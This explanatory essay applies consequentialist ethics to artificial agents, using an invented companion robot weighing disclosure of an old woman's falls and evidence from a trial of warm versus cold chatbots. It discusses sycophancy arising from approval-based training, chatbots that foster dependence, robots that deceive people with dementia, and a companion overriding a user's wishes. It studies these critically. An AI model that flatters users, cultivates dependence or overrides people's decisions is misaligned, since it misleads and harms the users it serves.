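# Consequentialist reasoning about artificial agents whose choices affect human welfare

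## The steps in a consequentialist judgement about an artificial agent

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of a choice depends only on the value of its consequences. Philosophers developed it with people and governments in mind, but its definition is not limited to human choosers. An artificial agent is a program or robot that selects actions itself, whether or not it is conscious or morally responsible. Examples include a chatbot that answers someone in distress, a program that allocates hospital beds, and a robot that keeps an old person company. When an agent's choices make people's lives better or worse, a consequentialist can judge them in much the same way as a person's choices.

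To judge an artificial agent's options, a consequentialist has to work out how each one would affect each person's welfare, meaning how well that person's life goes for them. She has to compare one person's gain with another's loss, combine gains and losses into a judgement of the whole outcome, and allow for uncertainty about what will happen. Other people hold different moral theories, and she may doubt her own. Finally, a person or machine has to act. Reasonable people disagree at each of these steps, and a different answer at any of them can change which option comes out best.

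Suppose a robot has agreed to keep a secret. For a consequentialist, the agreement does not by itself make it wrong to tell. According to the entry *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic view holds that breaking a promise is wrong only because of its future effects on other people. Here those effects include the hurt of the person whose secret gets out and her later reluctance to confide in anyone, and both count in full.

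### The three claims inside utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory, though people often mistakenly treat the two words as synonyms. The classic version, held by Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, combines many separate claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eleven and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

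A shorter analysis, from the economist Amartya Sen, is enough for most purposes. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) described welfarism as the view that one can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely by the utilities in it ("utility" is economists' usual word for welfare). Utilitarianism is a special case of welfarism that uses the sum of those utilities. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) described utilitarianism as a combination of three components: welfarism; sum-ranking, which orders outcomes by total welfare; and consequentialism, the view that agents should choose actions by their outcomes.

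Sen and Williams were interested in how much information welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism each discard. A welfarist describes an outcome with one number per person and ignores everything else about them. Sum-ranking adds those numbers into a single total, which does not show who had how much. Consequentialism extends this loss from outcomes to actions, so who did what to whom matters only if it changes the total. Sen and Williams compared the place of persons in this scheme to that of individual petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

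Sen and Williams meant this as an objection. The obvious utilitarian reply is that friendship, privacy and independence still count, because people fare worse without them. Sen and Williams accept that these things affect welfare, but object that the calculation then values them only for the welfare they happen to produce. The objection is relevant to an agent that handles confidences, because on the welfarist view a leaked secret does no harm if nobody's welfare falls.

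A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so there are several positions close to utilitarianism. A consequentialist can reject welfarism by valuing knowledge or respect for rights for their own sake. A consequentialist who accepts welfarism can still refuse to add up different people's welfare. Aggregation means combining different people's gains and losses into one judgement of an outcome, and adding them is only one way to do it. Sen and Williams mention economists who instead judge actions by the welfare of the worst-off person.

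Other authors divide the theory differently. The paper *Non-consequentialist utilitarianism* disputes that utilitarianism is simply a version of consequentialism, though most writers treat it as one. The introductory text *Types of Utilitarianism* names four elements: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism. Sen's list does not name impartiality because it is already part of a plain sum, in which a point of welfare adds the same amount to the total whoever enjoys it. Impartiality is worth stating explicitly for artificial agents because a customer who buys a robot may well expect it to take her side, while a utilitarian robot would count her neighbour's welfare equally with hers.

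### Hard choices and moral dilemmas

Philosophers use "moral dilemma" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who apply it to any painful choice. *Moral Dilemmas*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a situation in which morality requires the agent to do each of two things, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The agent therefore does wrong whatever she chooses. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who wants it back after losing his mind. This fails the last condition, because protecting people from harm plainly outweighs returning the weapon on time. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn in wartime between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with a mother who depended on him, is a better candidate. But according to the entry, even in a case like his, being unable to tell which obligation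 prevails does not show that neither does.

Dilemmas in this strict sense are of two kinds. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen illustrates both with David, who has absent-mindedly promised to telephone both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. David faces an obligation dilemma if a theory requires him to make each call, and a prohibition dilemma if all his options are wrong according to the theory, including calling nobody.

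If a consequentialist can rank all the options, morality never requires two incompatible acts, and something is always permissible. Suppose the agent has a finite list of options and can say of any two that one has better consequences or that they are equally good. Then at least one option has no better rival. If there is exactly one such option, it is required and the rest are forbidden. If several tie for best, each of them is permissible and none is required. Ranking by total welfare guarantees a complete ranking, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Sen counts this among the features that distinguish utilitarianism from a bare preference for equality, which on its own cannot rank two unequal distributions.

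The hardest case for this view comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die and threatens to kill both if she refuses. No principle ranks one child above the other. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that morality requires her to save one child or the other. This reply is logically consistent but offers little comfort, and a consequentialist can admit this, since choosing correctly does not make the loss any smaller. The consequentialist denies only that the mother does wrong whichever child she saves.

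Her escape from prohibition dilemmas depends on the outcomes being comparable. If two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, then neither is best. An agent who may do only what is best then has no permitted act, and the dilemma returns. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Suikkanen discusses, could not see why two acts should both be forbidden merely because nobody can rank them. Suikkanen adds that it is hard to say where incomparability stops. If keeping promises and avoiding harm were never comparable, a man who had promised to meet a friend at a café would face a dilemma even if turning up would cause her twenty years of excruciating pain. Hardly anyone would call that a dilemma. Anyone who claims that safety and privacy are incomparable in some choice a machine faces therefore has to say over what range they are incomparable, and why the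 range ends there.

### What changes when a machine chooses

An artificial companion is an artificial agent that maintains a personal relationship with a user. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) reports on an Oxford forum where researchers discussed software and robots that would stay with an "owner" for long periods and learn that person's preferences, habits and wishes. A European project was then building a Senior Companion, meant to keep lonely older people company and help them find information and react to emergencies. One existing device, a talking doll owned by an elderly Japanese woman, already did a little of this. It recorded how she moved about the house and could telephone the health authorities if sensors in the rooms showed a change in her routine. She kissed the doll and said she felt safe with it there.

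The doll's makers had decided in advance when it would make that call. Developers of far more capable machines do much the same, choosing what the machines will weigh, and how heavily, before any particular user has a problem. A human carer who is unsure what she values can work it out on the day, but for a machine much of that work has to be done earlier, and it is not always explicit. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, contrast agents that reason from written moral principles with agents that learn their behaviour from human feedback. They regard the design choices as moral choices in both cases, including the choice to put the question to a vote.

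A machine's policy, the rule that links situations to responses, also runs in many copies. Maria next door decides once whether to telephone Ruth's son, but a company that decides how its companion responds to a request for secrecy decides for every user who makes one, so a mistake that harms each of them slightly does great harm in total. Its customers will also adapt. If people learn that companions report falls, they will hide their falls from companions, and this counts as a consequence as much as anything that happens to the first user. Sen and Williams distinguish utilitarianism as a theory of personal morality from utilitarianism as a theory of public choice, and they find the demand for general rules that one can explain to others more plausible in the public case. Choosing a companion's policy looks much more like public choice, even though the companion speaks in private.

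Another step is to consider what information the machine has. A companion that is with its owner day and night may have better evidence about her life than her children or her doctor, so its judgements about her welfare may be better informed. For the same reason, she may feel betrayed if it discloses that information.

### Ruth's case

The following example and its figures are invented. Ruth is 78 and lives alone with an artificial companion. The companion knows she has fallen several times, and she asks it not to tell her son Daniel. Maria, a neighbour, helps her with everyday things. The companion can keep silent, tell Daniel, or persuade Ruth to tell him herself. Each figure in the table shows how well one person's life goes over the next year, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

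| What the companion does | Ruth | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Tells Daniel | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Persuades Ruth to tell him herself | 50 | 74 | 72 |

If the companion says nothing, Ruth keeps her secret but continues to fall, without the help that would make her falls less frequent. Her figure of 40 accounts for both the privacy and the injuries. Daniel's figure of 80 is for a year in which he does not know that anything is wrong, and Maria's is for a year in which she helps about as much as she does now.

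Telling Daniel brings Ruth to 55. That includes the benefit of rails in the bathroom and someone to check on her, minus her anger at the companion and her loss of control over who knows what. Daniel drops to 60 because he worries, travels and gives up weekends. Maria drops to 70 because he asks her to look in more often.

In this version of the story, the companion eventually persuades Ruth to speak, but she goes on falling without help for part of the year before she does. She therefore gets 50, a little less than if the companion simply disclosed the falls itself. Daniel gets 74, much more than in the row above, because he hears the news from his mother and they plan the help together, so less of it comes to him without warning. Maria, at 72, still makes some extra visits, but with notice.

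A welfarist may use only these nine numbers. She may not subtract ten more points from the second row because the companion broke a confidence, since Ruth's 55 already includes any harm that did to her. The table simplifies by treating each outcome as certain and by assuming that welfare can be measured and that a point of welfare is the same size for Ruth as for Daniel.

### From evaluation to action

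Baum and Slavkovik divide an artificial agent's moral reasoning into three stages. In moral evaluation, the agent identifies what matters morally about each option and judges how good or bad the option is. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In moral decision, it selects a permissible option and carries it out. Measuring Ruth's welfare, comparing it with Daniel's and combining the two all belong to evaluation, so the table does not yet show which options are permissible for the companion.

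An example from Baum and Slavkovik shows that assessment can change which options are permissible even when the evaluation stays the same. A content-moderation program has to decide whether to remove a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and has great historical importance. On one simple scoring, removing the post has one consideration in its favour and leaving it up has two. If the designers require at least two favourable considerations, only leaving it up is permissible. If they let any unfavourable consideration veto an option, neither option is permissible. The program then needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or putting off the decision, and Baum and Slavkovik count the handling of such cases as part of the agent's moral competence. A consequentialist who permits whatever ranks highest will always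 have a permissible option, for the reason already given about dilemmas, but developers who add vetoes or minimum standards may find that no option is permissible.

Across these stages the agent has to combine different kinds of things, and Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three sorts of aggregation. Value aggregation turns several morally relevant values into one overall value. These may be the welfare of different people, or different kinds of value, such as privacy and safety. One of the conditions they place on value aggregation requires the overall value to rise whenever another positive value is added. Judging an outcome by its worst-off person breaks this condition. If Ruth is the only person and her welfare is 40, the outcome scores 40, and it still scores 40 when Daniel is added with a welfare of 80. The framework is supposed to be minimal, but this condition excludes one of the rules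 that welfarists defend.

Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the different ways the world might be and the different moral views that might be correct. Baum and Slavkovik model it on expected value:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here a is an option, c a possible set of circumstances, v a way of valuing options, and Pr(c, v) the probability that c holds and v is the right way of valuing. The agent multiplies the option's value under each combination of c and v by the probability of that combination, then adds up the results. The formula treats doubt about whether Ruth will fall again exactly like doubt about whether utilitarianism is true. Treating them alike is convenient, but it is far from obviously right.

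Choice aggregation derives a collective choice from people's own rankings of the options, as an election does. It is easy to confuse with adding up welfare, because both combine information about each person into one answer. Ruth would rank silence first because she requested it, but silence has the lowest of her three welfare figures in the table. Whether someone can be worst off in the outcome she asked for depends on what welfare is.

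## Theories of welfare and what a machine can measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories of welfare as hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists in pleasant experience, will find nothing odd in Ruth's low figure of 40 for silence, since people often ask for things that make them miserable, but a desire theorist, who thinks that welfare consists in getting what you want, will suspect that the figure is wrong.

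A companion cannot observe Ruth's welfare directly under any of these theories. It has to use a stand-in, something it can record that usually rises and falls with her welfare. Every stand-in fails to track welfare in some situations, and a program that selects actions because they raise the stand-in is likely to end up in those situations.

### Hedonism and mood reports

Hedonism is the view that a person's welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Jeremy Bentham valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. In the simplest version, a person's welfare is the sum of each experience's intensity times its duration, with pain counted as negative.

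Bentham's sum implies that an oyster feeling very faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human being with eighty rich years. Many people dislike this conclusion. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by saying that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of higher quality. Critics reply that if a pleasure is worth more because it is noble, then something other than pleasantness is making it valuable, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. The same problem arises with artificial companions, because a machine that keeps its owner mildly content all day can score higher on Bentham's sum than an occasional evening with friends.

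To work out that sum for Ruth, her companion would need a record of how she feels at every moment. In practice, it can ask her to rate her mood from 0 to 10 a few times a day. These ratings will miss some of her worst moments, because she will not answer while she is lying on the bathroom floor.

Habituation causes a subtler problem. Psychologists have found that people get used to improvements, so short-term gains may not last. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this finding to argue against chatbots that aim at momentary boosts. Suppose the companion starts playing Ruth the dance music of her youth, and her rating rises from 5 to 8. By spring she hardly notices the music and is back at 5. A program that relied on the first week's ratings would have greatly overvalued the music.

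Getting used to a loss is harder to interpret. Ruth gives up her garden after a fall, rates her days at 3 for a month and then drifts back to 5. She may feel as good as before, in which case a hedonist should accept that her welfare has recovered, or she may now give a 5 to a duller day. Her companion would record the same numbers in both cases.

### Desire theories, choices and approval

Economists turned from pleasure to desire partly because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices seem to reveal what people want. On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants. Believing that she has it is not enough. If a mother wants her son to be safe and he is, she benefits even if someone has wrongly told her that he is dead. A companion would therefore have to know what Ruth wants and whether she has got it.

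Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. The simplest view counts only present desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests it with a furious boy who wants to shoot himself to punish his mother for keeping him out of a nightclub. He would plainly be better off putting down the gun. Counting desires over a whole life avoids this problem, but Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug raises another. The drug is free and plentiful and gives no pleasure, but once you are addicted you wake every morning with a strong desire for it, which you can always satisfy. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, you have a reason to become addicted.

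One remedy is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This does not handle the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside is like. Informed-desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if she knew all the facts other than facts about value. The standard test for this version is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that this would be her best life.

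Ruth's 40 is hard to defend on a present-desire theory. An informed-desire theorist can defend it if Ruth underestimates how likely she is to break a hip and lose the home she wants to stay in. But if Ruth does not want rails in her bathroom now, and would want them if she knew more, installing them satisfies no desire she has. A theorist who insists that the rails benefit her anyway has adopted an objective-list theory and is using hypothetical desires only as evidence of what belongs on the list.

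A record of choices is the obvious stand-in for desires, but it can mislead because people tend to stop wanting what they cannot have, a tendency known as adaptive preferences. For two years nobody has offered to drive Ruth to choir practice. She no longer mentions singing, and when the companion offers her a choir on the radio or a quiz show, she picks the quiz show. Her choices look the same as those of someone who is content watching quiz shows.

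A life-satisfaction scale, on which people rate their lives as a whole, has the same weakness. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that the life-satisfaction theory of welfare is really a desire theory about one's whole life. If so, Ruth can raise her score by wanting less from life.

Time spent with an AI companion is even easier to record, but compulsive use makes it a misleading measure of welfare. A man whose partner has left him might spend two hours every night asking his companion whether she might still write. A company that took time spent as a sign of welfare would count him among its happiest customers, even though he does not enjoy the conversations and sleeps badly. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar user, who keeps seeking reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing reply does little harm alone, but weeks of them can put off an honest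 look at the situation.

Approval ratings fail as a measure of welfare because people like to hear that they are right. Many developers train language models by asking people which of two replies they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Raters judge the replies before anyone has acted on the advice. Suppose Ruth asks whether it is reasonable to hide her falls, and the companion answers that anybody would want to protect their independence. She rates the reply highly, then falls again. Researchers call a model's tendency towards unjustified agreement sycophancy.

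*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) tested for this behaviour in advice about fake bus stops. Some care homes put up a bench and a sign where no bus ever comes, so that residents with dementia who want to leave will sit and wait. Kolb asked four models about these stops, using five versions of a question, five times each. The versions ranged from a neutral question to one from a ward manager who had already decided to set up a stop and wanted help. A language model then scored the 100 answers for seven qualities, such as acknowledging that the residents are being deceived. GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 on the neutral version to 4.0 on the ward manager's, and Mistral Large's fell from 6.0 to 0.2.

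These results are weaker evidence of sycophancy than they appear. All four models still averaged at least 5.0 on the fourth version, in which a nurse with agitated residents asked whether to introduce a bus stop. Most of the drop in scores came with the ward manager, who asked for practical help rather than an opinion, so the models may partly have been answering a narrower question. The scoring model was also one of the four under test, and no human raters validated the criteria. Still, the example shows a limit of approval ratings that better scoring would not remove, because the rating would come from the manager and not from the residents who would wait at the bus stop.

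An essay on the website Reducing Suffering nevertheless recommends preferences as the best target for machines. The author argues that a machine that satisfies people's preferences will not do something nobody wants. This works only if the machine has identified those preferences correctly, and it can get them wrong whether it infers them from records of choices, hours or ratings.

### Objective lists and health data

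Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples, and many lists include autonomy, which means living according to one's own judgment. Perfectionists say these things are good because they develop human nature, while other list theorists see no need for a single explanation. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they dislike is good for them. One response is a hybrid theory, on which something like friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it.

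A companion applying a list would have to judge whether Ruth has real friends and understands her own situation, which is much harder than recording her sleep, steps and falls. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which multiply years of life by a weight for health, normally between 0 for a state as bad as death and 1 for full health. Four years at a weight of 0.7 equal 2.8 quality-adjusted life years. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, describes these figures as rough measures of health that are often used as indicators of welfare.

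But health is only one entry. Ruth's companion could reduce her falls by persuading her to avoid the garden, the stairs and the walk to Maria's door. Her fall record would improve, but she would lose most of her reasons to get out of her chair.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a broader measure, built on an existing scheme with six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances. They would add behavioural and administrative records to questionnaires, and they want safeguards so that a gain in one domain cannot hide a serious loss in another. That would catch the case of Ruth's garden. But they have not yet calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial. A companion would also have to watch Ruth more closely to fill in more of the list, which is itself a loss if the list includes privacy or autonomy.

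### The comforting lie

Edith, another invented character, has dementia. Her husband died six years ago, and most afternoons she asks her companion where he is. It can tell her he is dead, tell her he has gone to the shops, or ask her how she met him.

Human carers face this choice constantly. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes Dresser's scale, which runs from distraction to outright lies. Dresser accepts outright lies only as a last resort to protect the person from harm. The paper also reports the case of a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye. He told her instead that he was going shopping, and she was less anxious because she expected him back soon.

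A hedonist starts with how each answer will make Edith feel. The truth gives her the grief of a new widow, and because she forgets, she may go through it again tomorrow. The lie gives her a calm afternoon, unless she waits at the door for her husband or suddenly remembers his funeral. A hedonist has no objection to lying as such, but need not favour the lie here, because asking Edith how she and her husband met may please her as much with less risk.

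The desire theorist has to weigh several desires. Edith wants her husband home, which no answer can achieve. She also wants to know where he is, and the lie leaves this desire unfulfilled even though she feels satisfied. Her desire not to suffer weighs against it. A theorist who counts desires over a whole life may also count what Edith wanted when she was well, including any request never to be lied to.

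On an informed-desire theory, it makes sense to consider what Edith would want the companion to say to her forgetful self if she understood how each answer would affect her. Simply imagining her as fully informed gives an odd result, because she would then know that her husband is dead and would not ask. Some people would choose to hear the truth and others would choose to hear that he is at the shops, so the companion would need information about which Edith would choose.

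An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good has to give the truth some weight even though it hurts Edith. But a fact she will forget within the hour adds little to her knowledge, and most lists also include freedom from pain. On a hybrid theory, the truth may not benefit her at all, since she does not welcome it.

Suppose Edith also has a robot cat and believes that it loves her. For a hedonist, her pleasure counts in full. A desire theorist has to find out what she wants. If she wants the cat to love her, her desire is unfulfilled, even though she will never find out, but if she wants something warm and purring on her lap, she has it. An objective list theorist can count her enjoyment but not the friendship.

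### Pleasure that depends on a mistake

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that when a lonely old person is given a robot pet, even her enjoyment of it does her no good. His main example was AIBO, a plastic dog that Sony advertised as a companion with real emotions. A robot has no experiences, he argued, so it cannot share anything with its owner or return her affection. People value love and grief because they value the relationships these feelings belong to, and he thought a relationship with an object that feels nothing is worthless. To love a robot as she would love a real dog, the owner must believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves her back. Her pleasure therefore depends on a delusion and, in his view, adds nothing to her life.

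Sparrow added that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He mainly criticized designers and manufacturers, who he said act wrongly if they intend or foresee the delusion. He did not object to robots as toys, which he compared to a television or a spinning top.

His position is difficult to hold because he agreed that a toy might lighten an old person's days, so the pleasure of being amused by a machine counts for something. He then needs to explain why her pleasure becomes worthless, and not just worth less than she thinks, when she grows fond of the machine. In a footnote he conceded that relationships founded on a mistake may bring other benefits. That concession better supports the weaker conclusion, that these relationships are worth less than they seem, than his claim that they add nothing.

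His argument also assumes that strong affection for a robot requires a false belief, which is partly a question of fact. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using social robots and could not establish which design features deceive them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. Some say that a robot deceives only people who take it for a real person or animal, while others think that creating the illusion of a mind is enough. Wang and colleagues distinguish deception from emotional engagement, and a woman could enjoy stroking a robot cat while knowing what it is.

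Sparrow supported his conclusion by adapting a thought experiment from Nozick (1974). In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick imagined a device that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because people want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. The *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes a further stage in which the machine would also turn you into the person you want to be and bring about real results in the world. Nozick believed that people would still refuse, because they want to live their own lives.

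In Sparrow's version, elderly grandparents lie in a drab nursing home, convinced they are going dancing and skiing. He expected few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed. He added that anyone who does not care whether happiness rests on an accurate view of the world could more simply give lonely people antidepressants or opiates.

The hedonist's best reply is to explain the reluctance to plug in without treating it as evidence about welfare. People get the most pleasure when they are absorbed in activities they value for their own sake, so it is useful for them to care about real achievements and real friends even if only pleasure is good in itself. This reply is stronger for Edith than for most people, because she can do so little with an accurate belief before she forgets it. The hedonist can reject opiates because they dull other pleasures and are dangerous, but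 she would have to accept a pill that had neither drawback.

Desire theorists can agree with Nozick without valuing reality for its own sake. Someone on the experience machine who wanted to write a novel has not written one, so her desire is unfulfilled. They can also agree with Sparrow about an owner who wants her robot to love her. But they disagree with him about an owner who knows that her cat is a machine and does not mind, and about a grandfather who sincerely prefers simulated dances.

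If pleasure is enough to justify a robot seal for a resident with dementia, it seems to justify robot carers for children, robot partners for lonely adults, and eventually an experience machine for everybody. The worry is that people might feel better at every step and still end up diminished. One way to prevent this is to recognise individual rights that gains in welfare cannot override, such as a right not to be deceived. A more practical worry is that researchers often compare a care robot with a live animal or with nothing, when the likely effect of a cheap robot is that a human visitor comes less often.

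A consequentialist can fully accept the practical worry. She should compare the robot with the best care actually available, and count the harm of withholding the robot from someone who would otherwise be alone. The slide towards the experience machine is mainly a problem for hedonists. A list theorist who values friendship can stop well before that point without appealing to rights, and so can a desire theorist if people want friends who are real.

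### Aiming at long-term welfare

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in version of their language models that aims at users' long-term welfare. They point out that what feels good now often differs from what helps later: an athlete suffers for a personal record, and a smoker enjoys a habit he despises. People trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things. Training a model on immediate ratings teaches it to avoid saying such things.

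The main technical obstacle is that effects on welfare appear late. If a user regrets a decision six weeks after discussing it with a chatbot, it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies contributed. Developers fall back on approval and engagement because these are immediately measurable. Anderson and colleagues suggest surveying consenting users again days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

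They also describe ways to use later outcomes in training. The method that needs the fewest resources is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to welfare, such as helping a person live with uncertainty. A developer could instead train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The method that needs the most resources is to compare whole conversations and favour those that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

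Anderson and colleagues do not commit to one theory of welfare, but any measure they choose favors some theories over others. The PERMA Profiler is a short objective list, while the Satisfaction with Life Scale fits a desire theory about one's whole life. Regret is closer to informed desire, because it depends on what a person wants once she knows how things turned out. A familiar weakness of this measure is that a model could reduce regret by making people content with bad choices instead of helping them choose well.

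Critics object that long-term measurement is noisy and invites surveillance. Proponents reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that engagement targets already shape people's lives without an audit. The point about engagement targets is a fair criticism of current practice, but it does not show that long-term measurements would be accurate enough to train on.

A more basic objection is that a machine is paternalistic if it puts a person's good above her stated wishes. Anderson and colleagues answer it by letting users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or change its role. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people. Their safeguards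 would also do little for Edith, who could not remember which role she had chosen.

A theory of welfare does not by itself justify interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold that friendship is good for Ruth whether or not she wants it, and still think that nobody may force it on her. A welfarist consequentialist can count Ruth's anger and lost independence against interfering, but has no further objection if interfering would still be better for overall welfare.

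If Ruth chose a coach, it could press her to tell Daniel about the falls, and she could order it to stop, but it could not overrule her and phone him. That rules out the option with her highest welfare figure, 55, and leaves her with 50 if she agrees to tell him and 40 if she refuses. Anderson and colleagues could argue that this loss is necessary for people to be willing to confide in an assistant. They could also argue that no companion can measure Ruth's welfare well enough to be confident that 55 is more than 50, and the track record of the available proxy measures supports this.

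## Evidence on the welfare of people who use AI companions

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults, 2,028 of whom signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People enjoyed a warm, friendly chatbot more than a cold one, but the difference shrank over the month. Those who talked to the warm chatbot were sadder to part from it, and their mental health at the end was no better than that of people who had talked to the cold one.

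### Varying a chatbot's warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Kirk and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of replies, one meant to build a relationship with the user and the other meant to avoid one. They used these pairs to train a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model more distant. Adding half the vector has a milder effect.

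The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five levels of warmth: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, said it had feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user's life. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. At 0, it behaved as Meta had released it.

Steering a model to be warm or cold is more complicated than giving it written instructions, but it is harder for users to override. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users asking for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

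In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People with a warmer chatbot therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial cannot distinguish the effects of the two.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five strengths. They also randomised the topic, which was either the person's own emotional life or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes, and 91% of those who began completed the month. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the studies, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

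### Liking and wanting come apart

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel an urge to return to a machine that bores him.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate each conversation from 0 to 100, then compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. On average over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People came to enjoy the warm versions less and the cold ones more, at about the same rate.

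Attachment, however, increased. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. These ratings were 6.0 points higher among users of the warm versions, and they rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warmer ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, which makes it hard to interpret. For the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant finished until Monday, but in the fourth it meant finished for good. Participants may have been reacting to that change, in which case the figures are not evidence that attachment grew steadily.

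Kirk and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on ratings. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye without extra pay. About 44% stayed. Politeness may explain many of these farewells, but the odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Farewell rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

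Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues then scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same behaviour. The median 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.3, not far from the +0.5 at which people became most attached.

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. In another 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. In the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version discusses feelings and the cold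 one discusses politics.

The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so those numbers may be less alarming than they sound. It puts someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point in the same group as someone who cannot stop using their companion.

Using a warm version for a month also made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, though most still thought they are not. This partly supports Sparrow's suspicion that people who are fond of a machine tend to be mistaken about its feelings, but it does not show that they must be mistaken to be fond of it.

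### One chatbot, three verdicts

Suppose a company wants to choose between a warm and a cold version of its AI companion based on which is better for users. The trial's results favour different versions depending on what the company takes as a sign of welfare.

| Sign of welfare | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Which version looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher | Warm |
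| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Warm, unless the wish is a sign of dependence |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) | Neither |
| Social health after a month | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations higher) | Neither |

The mood result is the obvious one for a hedonist to use, but it is small, and the improvement in mood from the warm versions faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues recorded mood only for people discussing their emotional lives, so the result may not hold for other conversations.

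Users' wish to continue is the measure closest to what a company sees in its subscription figures. On a simple desire theory, it might count in favour of the warm version, but it would also rise if users were becoming dependent, as would time spent with a companion.

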